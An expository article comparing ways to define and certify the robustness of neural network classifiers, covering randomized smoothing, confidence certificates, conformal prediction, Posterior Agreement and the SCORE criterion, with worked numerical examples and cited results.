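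Researchers who look for proofs of robustness also use the label. An annual competition tests programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that, for a robustness task, a program must either find a permitted input for which another class wins or prove that none exists. The 2026 benchmarks included classifiers for malware and traffic signs. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of image classifier by how often their labels flip and by the radius that randomized smoothing certifies.

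### Certifying a label by majority vote

The Lipschitz certificate described earlier needs a bound on how fast the logits can change. Randomized smoothing needs no such bound. It works with any classifier, however large, and uses only its labels. The drawback is that the guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the original one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives this procedure:

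1. Make many copies of the input, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Run the original classifier on every copy and record its label.
3. Return the most common label.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let $p_B$ be an upper bound on that probability for any other label. The majority label then stays the same for every perturbation with Euclidean length below

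$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.05)$ is about −1.645.

If the noise level is 0.5, "car" gets 95% of the votes, and no other label can get more than 5%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.82. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length could change one value by 0.82, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.015 each (just under 4/255).

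To see why the formula holds, think of the noisy copies as a cloud centered on $x$. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. We know that the classifier labels 95% of the original cloud "car", and we want to know how small that share could be in the moved cloud. For any noisy image $z$, the ratio of its density in the moved cloud to its density in the original cloud is

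$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the "car" vote therefore falls furthest if the classifier labels the images with the lowest ratios "car". These images all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For that side to contain 95% of the original cloud, the boundary must be 1.645 standard deviations from $x$, a distance of 0.82.

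A perturbation of length 0.5 towards the boundary leaves a distance of 0.32, or 0.645 standard deviations, so "car" still gets at least 74% of the votes. In the worst case, its share falls to 50% only when the perturbation reaches length 0.82. With more than two classes, the runner-up can gain votes while the winner loses them. In the worst case, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the winner's share falls by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ of the runner-up's share rises by the same amount. The two values meet when each has covered half the gap, which explains the factor $\sigma/2$.

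Vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its majority label. Within the radius, the label certificate still allows the winning share to fall from 95% to just over 50%, and limiting that fall requires a certificate for confidence.

In practice, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. The experiments in the paper used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound on its share, then assigned all the remaining probability to the runner-up. The 95% in the example has to be this lower bound, not the observed share. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The method correctly classified and certified 49% of the ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, and 12% at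 a radius of 3 with more noise.

Recent work tries to reduce these drawbacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as locally linear to work out the effect of the noise, and certifies inputs almost ten times faster. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. It instead extends Lipschitz certificates, which involve no chance of error, to networks with billions of parameters.

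A certificate can also greatly understate a classifier's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy under actual attacks was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to conservative statistical estimates from only 200 samples. The attacks may also have been weak, because they targeted a substitute model rather than the one under test.

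### A classifier that gives the same answer to everything

A constant classifier passes the label test, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make the same point about certificates in *Position*. They imagine a classifier for which one class gets 75% of the noisy votes at every input. Every input then receives a certificate, with a radius of about 0.34 at a noise level of 0.5. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe a certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, which does not show whether the current label is right.

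The usual reply is to report accuracy as well, or to use robust accuracy, which counts only inputs whose predicted label is both correct and stable. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so the constant classifier gets a robust accuracy of 10%. Switching to the output criterion would not help, because a constant classifier's probabilities never change either.

This reply works on a test set, where the true labels are available. It doesn't help someone who receives a certificate for a new, unlabelled input, so Cullen and colleagues' warning still applies there.

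Reporting ordinary accuracy also shows how much it drops when a model is made more stable. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design. Depending on the leaderboard, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images.

### Failures near a tie

Input B fails the label test because 0.02 of probability moved from one class to another. It seems odd to group this with a shift from 99% "car" to 99% "airplane".

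The label criterion also allows graded measures, which can separate the two cases that a pass-or-fail score treats alike. Szegedy and colleagues originally measured the distance to the nearest label change, which does separate them. The smoothing radius also separates them. If the noisy votes split 36%, 34% and 30%, the formula gives a radius of about 0.014 at a noise level of 0.5, compared with 0.82 in the earlier example. One could also report the logit margin, but unlike the distance, it depends on the scale of the logits.

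A defender of the label criterion should still accept that input B is fragile. If a trivial edit changes where the spam filter puts a message, the message ends up in the wrong place, however close the probabilities were. Someone who thinks the classifier handled B well is judging how it represents its evidence, but the label criterion is a test of what the system does.

The label criterion still needs a small tolerance when classes are nearly tied. Computers round numbers, so two programs running the same network can disagree about which class scored highest. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organizers of the 2026 competition re-ran each proposed counterexample in one fixed software setup and accepted it as proof of a failure only if it met the conditions exactly. If it missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001, the program that found it still earned full points, but the organizers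 did not penalize programs that had reported the classifier robust. In earlier years they had applied a tolerance to the conditions themselves, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

### Why a label cannot be stable everywhere

Suppose we require the label to stay the same within a distance $\epsilon$ of every possible input. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and a photograph of a car is 10 units from one of an airplane, we can blend one into the other in 20 steps of length 0.5. The label can't change at any step, so the two photographs must have the same label. The same argument works for any two images, and for any connected set of inputs, so only a constant classifier meets the requirement.

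Output-distribution invariance avoids this problem because the probabilities can shift a little at each step and still end up far from where they started. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a guarantee that holds at every input.

One way to keep the label criterion workable is to apply it only around actual data points. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) shows that two points with different labels can both be stable only if they are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within $\epsilon$ of both and would need both labels. If all differently labelled points in a finite data set are that far apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest data point is stable at every point in the set.

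However, some inputs may have no certain label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) argues that no classifier can be robust where the classes overlap, and estimates a ceiling of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun present this ceiling as independent of the classifier, but the best model on RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. Unless the two figures assume different perturbation sizes, either AutoAttack misses many harmful perturbations or the ceiling is too low. The second is quite possible, because the ceiling depends on an estimate of how images are distributed.

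Testing only around data points also leaves the classifier's behavior elsewhere unchecked. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images necessarily matched people's choices about half the time on average, because exactly one classifier in each disagreeing pair matches the person. A better test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So a stable label around test images doesn't ensure that the boundaries between classes lie where people would put them.

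The other solution is to let the classifier abstain near its boundaries. Leino and colleagues require that any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other either get the same label or include at least one abstention. To achieve this, they add an extra output for abstaining. If $j$ is the predicted class and $K_i$ is a Lipschitz constant for the logit of class $i$, the score of the extra output is

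$$z_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\left(z_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\right).$$

The abstention score adds to each rival's logit the most it could gain on the predicted class within distance $\epsilon$. The network abstains if the score exceeds the predicted class's logit. Suppose the top two logits are 5 and 3, both constants are 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5. The score is 4, so the network gives its label. If the second logit were 4.5, the score would be 5.5 and the network would abstain.

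A network that always abstains also meets the requirement, so Leino and colleagues count every abstention as an error in training and in the final score. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their network gave a correct and certified label for 63% of test images at a radius of 1.58.

Abstention creates a new boundary, between answering and not answering, that an attacker can target. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* describes how a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius could bring the vote close to even. The true majority label would stay the same, but a procedure that uses only a sample of the votes would often abstain. Without an attacker, abstention is rare if the sample is large. On ImageNet, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% with 10,000. The harm from a forced abstention depends on the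 system. A spam filter can pass the message to a person, but a car that fails to read a traffic sign still has to choose an action.

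## The case for requiring the whole output to stay close

People who favor output-distribution invariance base their case on systems that depend on a classifier's probabilities, even if users only see the labels. For example, a system that abstains on doubtful inputs usually measures doubt by the classifier's confidence.

### Decisions that use more than the label

Suppose a classifier gives a scan a 0.95 probability of "tumour", and a perturbation lowers it to 0.75. The label stays the same, but several things that depend on the output may not:

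- A hospital that refers every scan with confidence below 0.80 to a radiologist now refers this one.
- A clinic that sees patients in order of tumour probability moves this patient behind someone at 0.85.
- A doctor who reads "tumour, 75%" may order another test before operating, where "tumour, 95%" would have settled the matter.

An ensemble that averages the probabilities of several classifiers can change its label even if none of its members does. If three classifiers give "tumour" probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40, the average is 0.57 and the ensemble predicts a tumour. If a perturbation lowers the first to 0.60, that classifier still predicts a tumour, but the average falls to 0.47 and the ensemble no longer does. A limit on how far the members' outputs can move would also apply to the ensemble, because if no member moves by more than $\delta$ in total variation, neither does their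 average.

We can treat each decision as another label, as in the earlier hospital example, only if we know the decisions. A company that sells one classifier to twenty hospitals may not know their thresholds, and a hospital can change its threshold later. Nobody can specify the exact confidence at which a doctor starts to hesitate.

A limit on total variation covers all of these uses, because total variation equals the largest change in the probability of any group of classes. For input A, the combined probability of the second and third classes rose from 0.30 to 0.60, and this change of 0.30 is the total variation. If the tolerance is 0.02, a perturbation can change a threshold decision about any class or group of classes only if the original probability was within 0.02 of the threshold.

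Few certificates offer anything like this. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, note that certification methods deal almost exclusively with the predicted class, although confidence drives what happens next in healthcare. (Their own method bounds changes in calibration, using an approximate limit on how fast confidence can change.)

### The label function as a training target

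Casadio and colleagues add an argument about training. One way to train a network to satisfy a requirement is to turn the requirement into a penalty and add it to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^* = \alpha\,\mathcal{L} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_C$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures errors on the training examples, $\mathcal{L}_C$ measures violations of the requirement, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. Training needs the gradient of both terms. Argmax has no useful gradient, but the distance between two softmax outputs does, so standard robustness can be used directly as a penalty.

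Strong classification robustness avoids argmax, but it refers to the true class, so its penalty mixes accuracy with stability, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ no longer separate the two aims. The network's own answer can replace the true label. Casadio and colleagues say it can't, because finding that answer requires argmax, but a training program can compute the predicted label at the original input, hold it fixed, and penalize any loss of probability for that class at the perturbed input. The gradient then passes only through the probability, so argmax doesn't have to be differentiable.

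A quantity can be awkward to train on and still be the right thing to test. Accuracy isn't differentiable either, but people still judge classifiers by it.

### Certifying confidence by averaging scores

Randomized smoothing counts one vote per noisy copy of the input. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%. An input can therefore have a large certified radius even if the network is unsure about nearly every copy.

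Their method averages the softmax outputs of the noisy copies and predicts the class with the highest average. Let $\bar{p}(x)$ be the average score of that class at $x$, and let $\sigma$ be the noise level. For any perturbed input $x'$ at distance $R$, the simple version of their bound is

$$\bar{p}(x') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{p}(x)) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the noise level is 0.5 and a class's average score is 0.95, the bound guarantees an average score of only about 0.74 after a perturbation of length 0.5. The class still has the highest score because no other class can exceed 0.26.

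This is the same 0.74 that a 95% share of the votes gave earlier. The simple bound uses only the average, so it must hold for the worst classifier with that average. That classifier gives the class a score of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, which makes its scores equivalent to votes.

The label certificate guarantees that the label won't change up to a distance of 0.82, but the bound guarantees an average score above 0.80 only up to 0.40. A hospital that refers scans scoring below 0.80 needs the 0.40 limit, which the label certificate can't provide.

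The simple bound also limits the whole output. The total score of any group of classes lies between 0 and 1, so the same reasoning applies to it. The largest possible fall, for any group at any input, is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{R}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

and this is therefore a limit on the total variation. For perturbations of length 0.1 at a noise level of 0.5, it is about 0.08. Score averaging thus produces a classifier that satisfies output-distribution invariance at every possible input, with a known tolerance. No useful classifier can satisfy label invariance at every input, as the blend from car to airplane showed. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, though, and not to the network it came from.

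### Why the distribution of scores gives a tighter bound

The scores on the noisy copies contain more information than their average. Suppose the class scores exactly 0.55 on every copy. Because Gaussian noise can reach any point, the score must be 0.55 almost everywhere, so no perturbation can change the average. The simple bound uses only the average, so at a noise level of 0.5 it guarantees the class's lead only up to a distance of 0.06.

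Kumar and colleagues use this extra information by choosing cut-offs $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$ and recording the share $r_j$ of noisy copies that score at least $s_j$. Reaching a cut-off is a yes-or-no matter, so the vote argument limits how far each share can fall. Adding up the pieces, with $s_0 = 0$, gives

$$\bar{p}(x') \ge \sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(r_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

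The table shows three ways to get an average of 0.95, with the score each one guarantees at a distance of 0.5 and a noise level of 0.5.

| Scores on the noisy copies | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 1 on 95% of copies, 0 on the rest | 0.74 |
| 1 on half of the copies, 0.90 on the other half | 0.92 |
| 0.95 on every copy | 0.95 |

In the middle row, 100% of the copies score at least 0.90, and that share cannot fall. The share that scores 1 can fall from 50% to 16%, so the guarantee is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.916.

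These figures assume we know the shares exactly. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error, which means subtracting about 0.006 from every observed share. For the flat score of 0.55, this reduces the distance within which the class is certain to lead from infinity to about 0.58, which is still roughly ten times the distance the simple bound gives.

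In 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers counted the images that a network classified correctly with a guaranteed confidence above a given threshold. The distribution-based bound certified clearly more images than the simple bound, for example at a radius of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 it usually certified more even when they gave the simple bound the best possible average.

Kumar and colleagues also compared certified label radii with the networks' softmax scores and found very little correlation. On CIFAR-10 some images had high scores but small radii, and on ImageNet many had low scores but large radii. The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks, because the sampling procedure cannot certify a radius above about 0.95 at the noise level they used, and many images reached that limit. They add that a certified confidence may still be a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct.

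### Later uses of the confidence bound

Later researchers have mostly applied the bound to the choice of which labels to include in a prediction set. In conformal prediction, a system returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It computes the true class's score on each of a set of labelled images, finds the threshold that 90% of those scores exceed, and returns every class that scores above it for a new image. An attacker can break the guarantee by pushing the true class's score from just above the threshold to just below it, whether or not the top class changes.

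Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, prevent this with the distribution-based bound. They keep a class if its score on the unperturbed image could have been above the threshold. This enlarges the sets less than the simple bound does. After correction for sampling error, the simple bound's sets contained nearly all ten CIFAR-10 classes at large radii, while the distribution-based bound's sets stayed small.

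Robust conformal prediction also now takes less computation. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) check only whether each noisy copy of the input scores above the threshold. In their main setup, a class enters the prediction set if at least 60% of copies score above the threshold for that class. To protect against perturbations up to 0.125 at a noise level of 0.25, their formula lowers the required share to about 40%. On CIFAR-10, their method produced smaller sets with about 150 noisy copies than earlier methods did with thousands. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of copies to one.

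Even a certificate for the label can depend on a stable score. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the sampling used in smoothing with a faster test, such as whether confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs pass the test after an attacker has flipped their label. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the faster test certified 56% of images with 51 runs of the network per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs. The faster test's guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

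### Posterior Agreement

A certificate covers one input at a time, but Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a score for a whole test set. They require that a robustness measure not rise as the change to the inputs gets stronger, and that it distinguish models only by how they respond to that change, not by how well they perform the task. Robust accuracy fails the second requirement. A classifier that always gives the same answer and one that is always right are equally unaffected by the change, they argue, but their accuracies differ.

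Their measure, Posterior Agreement, compares the outputs for each test image $x_i$ and its altered version $x'_i$. It multiplies all logits by a common factor $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature, and applies softmax. Then it sums, over the classes, the product of the two probabilities. This sum is the probability that two labels match if we draw one at random from each output. For $N$ images and $K$ classes, the score is

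$$\mathrm{PA} = \max_{\beta \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\!\Big( K \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(x_i;\beta)\, p_j(x'_i;\beta) \Big).$$

The score runs from 0 to $\ln K$ and needs no true labels. A large $\beta$ makes every output nearly certain, which rewards pairs with the same top class and penalizes pairs with different ones. A small $\beta$ weakens both effects. Because the search covers every $\beta$, rescaling a classifier's logits doesn't change its score.

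Suppose there are ten images and two classes. Nine images keep their label with a logit gap of 2 before and after the change, and the tenth flips. The Posterior Agreement score is about 0.62 out of a possible 0.69 if the tenth image goes from a gap of 0.1 in favor of one class to 0.1 in favor of the other, and about 0.15 if those gaps are 4 instead. Counting flips gives 90% stability in both cases. Posterior Agreement separates a flip near a tie from a confident reversal, as one would want for input B.

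It is much less useful for input A. If no label flips, the best $\beta$ is infinite and the score is perfect, however much the confidence has changed. So it doesn't test output-distribution invariance, although Carvalho and colleagues describe it as a measure based on confidence. It is closer to a flip count that weights each flip by how decisive it was. In practice, their search for $\beta$ stops after a fixed number of steps, so the scores they report also depend somewhat on how confident each model was at the start.

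They compared Posterior Agreement with the attack failure rate, which counts unsuccessful attacks, on six CIFAR-10 models. Under a PGD attack, the two measures mostly agreed, but the failure rate rated the one undefended model too highly, especially when perturbations were small or only some of the images had been attacked. Posterior Agreement was consistently poor for that model. The undefended model was about as confident when the attack caused an error as when it was right, whereas the most robust model was much less confident when the attack caused an error.

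Some of this disagreement may come from weak attacks. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a strong attack can reveal such a model's weakness through its labels alone. Carvalho and colleagues also ran attacks from AutoAttack and found them much more effective than their PGD attack. Under these attacks, both measures ranked the ImageNet defenses in the same order, although the failure rate did so only once about 80% of the images were attacked. Posterior Agreement may be most useful when attacks are weak or rare.

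Posterior Agreement doesn't always meet its own first requirement. In a test with handwritten 4s and 9s, Carvalho and colleagues changed up to five features of the images, such as color, position and texture. With all five changed, accuracy fell, but Posterior Agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. They explain that robustness also depends on which features a network learns in training, and suggest testing every combination of changed features.

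### Choosing a distance and a tolerance

Critics of the output criterion can object that its result depends on two arbitrary choices, the distance measure (total variation rather than KL divergence) and the threshold (0.10 rather than 0.05). The choice of criterion matters in practice. Casadio and colleagues used a verifier to check eight networks. None met their Lipschitz condition on any test image, but one met standard robustness on every image.

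One reply is to derive both choices from the costs of the decision. Suppose an action costs $c_i$ if the true class is $i$, and every cost lies between 0 and $C$. When the output moves from $p$ to $q$, the expected cost of the action changes by at most

$$\Big| \sum_i c_i q_i - \sum_i c_i p_i \Big| \le C \cdot \mathrm{TV}(p, q),$$

because the total probability that moves between classes is the total variation, and each unit of it changes the cost by at most $C$. If the worst outcome costs $10,000 and a hospital can accept an error of $200 in its estimates, the tolerance is 0.02. The distance is no longer arbitrary either, since total variation is what appears in the bound.

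By the same argument, a choice between two actions is safe when their expected losses differ by more than $2C\delta$. If every wrong label has a loss of 1 and every right one a loss of 0, this becomes the earlier rule that the gap between the top two probabilities must exceed $2\delta$.

But once we know the decision and how bad each outcome would be, we could test directly whether the decision changes. That test is the label criterion with the possible decisions as its labels. A tolerance is most useful when one classifier serves many decisions, and it must then be small enough for the decision most sensitive to changes in the output.

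The temperature problem has a similar answer. Rescaling the logits can make the same classifier pass or fail, but the temperature is part of the system a hospital uses. The hospital applies its threshold to the probabilities the system displays, so changing the temperature would change which patients get referred.

Researchers can also report both criteria. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines one measure for the final label and another for the underlying probabilities. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that reproduce the behavior of the whole, tests separately whether the class stays the same and whether the change in every output stays within a limit.

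### Constant and nearly constant outputs

A constant classifier passes both the output test and the label test. Carvalho and colleagues call such a classifier robust by definition and treat accuracy as measuring a different aspect of a model.

A classifier at a very high temperature also passes the output criterion, because its outputs are almost uniform. Its labels are still correct, so reporting accuracy doesn't expose the problem. An evaluator has to check the quality of the probabilities too, for example with the average cross-entropy loss. With 1,000 classes, almost uniform outputs give a loss of about 6.9, no better than guessing.

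### Inputs whose probabilities should change

Casadio and colleagues observe that a data set may contain uncertain images, for which a small perturbation ideally should change the class. They use this as an objection to classification robustness. The output criterion handles such images better when the change in probability is small, so input B can change its label without failing that criterion.

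A larger change to the input is a problem for both criteria. Carvalho and colleagues tested a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and added adjectives that reinforced each review's sentiment. The model became more confident and more accurate, but its Posterior Agreement fell. They present this as correct because the measure is meant to detect sensitivity, not performance. But a review with more praise is better evidence of a positive opinion, so a good classifier should become more confident.

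The usual defense is to limit the perturbation set to changes that have no bearing on the answer. That is reasonable for faint noise on a clear photograph, but harder for an ambiguous input. For example, a handwritten digit might be a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and one short stroke across the top might make it a 9 with probability 0.8. A classifier that tracks this change correctly shifts its output by 0.40 in total variation, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.10. Raising the tolerance to 0.40 would let it pass, but would also let the probability of an unmistakable 4 fall from 0.99 to 0.59 for no reason.

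## The case for letting probabilities follow the evidence

The right amount of change in the output depends on the image, so no single tolerance suits both the ambiguous digit and the unmistakable 4. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead require the output at each perturbed input to match the true class probabilities there, which they call local equivariance. By this criterion, a shift of 0.40 is right for the ambiguous digit but wrong for the unmistakable 4.

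The true probability of a class for a given image is that class's share of all the cases that would produce exactly that image. Two writers can produce the same image and mean different digits, even though each knows which digit she meant. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog.

Under this criterion, we can't judge from the outputs alone how well the classifier handled inputs A and B. The label flip on input B was correct if the true probabilities changed just as the outputs did. If the true probabilities for input A stayed the same, at least one of its two outputs was wrong.

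### Two versions of robust error

Adversarial training, the most common way to make a network robust, trains it on perturbed inputs chosen to raise its loss. Madry and colleagues gave the usual objective in 2018. Write $p^*(x)$ for the true class probabilities at $x$ and $p(x)$ for the softmax output. In the form that Pang and colleagues use, the usual robust error is

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big],$$

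and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), is

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

The usual error and SCORE are both evaluated at the worst perturbed input $x'$. The usual error compares the classifier's output at $x'$ with the true probabilities at the original input, while SCORE compares it with the true probabilities at $x'$. A classifier that always gives the true probabilities therefore has a SCORE of zero, but its usual error is zero only if those probabilities are constant across each perturbation set.

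Pang and colleagues accept that the true label stays the same under a small perturbation. But they argue that the usual definition of robust error goes further and requires every class probability to stay the same, which makes the trained model too smooth.

### A model that beats the truth

Suppose an input is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. There are two classes, and the true probability of the first is 0.60 at −1, 0.75 at 0 and 0.90 at 1. A perturbation can move an input to a neighboring number. The first class is more probable at all three inputs, so the true label never changes.

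A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a usual error of 0.092 nats at input 0, the largest divergence between the true 0.75 and the outputs 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Its error is 0.054 at input −1 and 0.072 at input 1, so the average is 0.073. A flat model that outputs 0.75 everywhere has errors of 0.054, 0 and 0.072 at inputs −1, 0 and 1, with a lower average of 0.042.

| Model | Usual error (KL) | SCORE (KL) | Usual error (total variation) | SCORE (total variation) |
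|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.073 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.75 everywhere | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The usual error ranks a model that ignores the input above one that is exactly right, while SCORE ranks the exactly right model higher. Output-distribution invariance has the same flaw as the usual error, since at a tolerance of 0.10 the model that ignores the input passes and the exactly right one fails.

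Pang and colleagues ran a similar test with a small network, 60,000 training examples and a single number as input. The network trained on the usual error didn't converge to the true probabilities. The one trained on SCORE came close, and they attribute the remaining gap to the network's size. They repeated the test with only six examples and concluded that SCORE makes better use of scarce data. But SCORE training used the true probabilities at every perturbed point, which nobody has in practice, so the six-example comparison is hardly fair.

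### The bound and its constant

Minimizing SCORE directly on real data would require knowing how the true probabilities change with the input. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this, but their estimates were too noisy to train on. They instead related SCORE to the usual error, which training can reduce. Replace KL in both definitions with any distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality, as total variation does and KL doesn't. Then

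$$\lvert R_{\text{usual}} - C \rvert \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} d\big(p^*(x),\, p^*(x')\big)\Big].$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within a perturbation set, and it doesn't depend on the model. To get the upper bound, go from the truth at $x'$ to the output at $x'$ by way of the truth at $x$:

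$$d\big(p^*(x'), p(x')\big) \le d\big(p^*(x'), p^*(x)\big) + d\big(p^*(x), p(x')\big).$$

Taking the worst case of each term and averaging over inputs gives $C + R_{\text{usual}}$. The lower bound follows from the same inequality with the terms rearranged.

In the three-number example, $C$ is 0.15 in total variation. The true model's usual error is exactly 0.15. The flat model's usual error is 0.10, so the bound places its SCORE between 0.05 and 0.25. Its actual SCORE is 0.15.

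A perfect model always has a usual error equal to $C$, so any model that gets below $C$ must be wrong somewhere. Pang and colleagues observed this in their one-dimensional test, where $C$ was about 0.12 in Euclidean distance. As they trained the network to reduce the usual error, its SCORE fell for about 100 steps. Once the usual error dropped below 0.12, SCORE began to rise while the usual error kept falling.

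They suggest that this could explain why robust networks often get worse late in training. Nobody can compute $C$ on real data, and a network can also lower its training error by memorizing its examples, so other explanations are still possible.

### Squared error instead of KL

The bound gives a reason to train with a distance instead of KL, but plain distances worked badly. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with several losses and three learning rates. The best accuracy under a PGD attack was 47.76% with the sum of absolute differences and 53.02% with KL. Squared error, the square of the Euclidean distance, reached 54.63%. They extended the bound to squared distances, then tested squared error under AutoAttack in both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs for the original and perturbed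 inputs.

| Training method | Loss | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

These are averages over five runs. With TRADES, the gain of 2.03 points on unperturbed images is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain of 0.30 points under AutoAttack is smaller than the standard deviation of the squared-error runs (0.35). With ordinary adversarial training, the clear gain is instead under attack. The squared-error runs also used half the learning rate of the KL runs, so the loss wasn't the only thing that changed.

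The same substitution in an earlier method, with a larger network and a million generated images, raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 85.97% to 88.10%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.73% to 61.51%. Some of that gain may come from a lower weight on the TRADES penalty. When Pang and colleagues lowered the weight from 6 to 2, using squared error throughout, accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 86.64% to 89.28%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 60% and 61.2%.

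None of these networks learned from the true probabilities at perturbed inputs. The squared-error loss still pulls the output at $x'$ towards the label of $x$, as the usual error does. Since $C$ is the same for every model, minimizing the upper bound on SCORE is equivalent to minimizing the usual error. The experiments are good evidence that squared error is a useful training loss, but weak evidence for local equivariance. Squared error may help because KL puts more weight on examples the network gets badly wrong, a difference Pang and colleagues mention.

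### Does the definition cause the loss of accuracy?

Pang and colleagues attribute the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness partly to how robust error is defined. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) show that the trade-off can arise even when perturbation does not change the truth, so that $C$ is zero.

In one example, the true function looks like a staircase, flat around each whole number and rising in between. Almost all the data lie at the whole numbers. With few examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is nearly right at those points. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each training example, and this more complicated function does worse at points outside the training set. The gap between the two methods closes as the number of examples grows. On CIFAR-10, too, the accuracy gap between ordinary and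 adversarial training narrowed with more of the training images.

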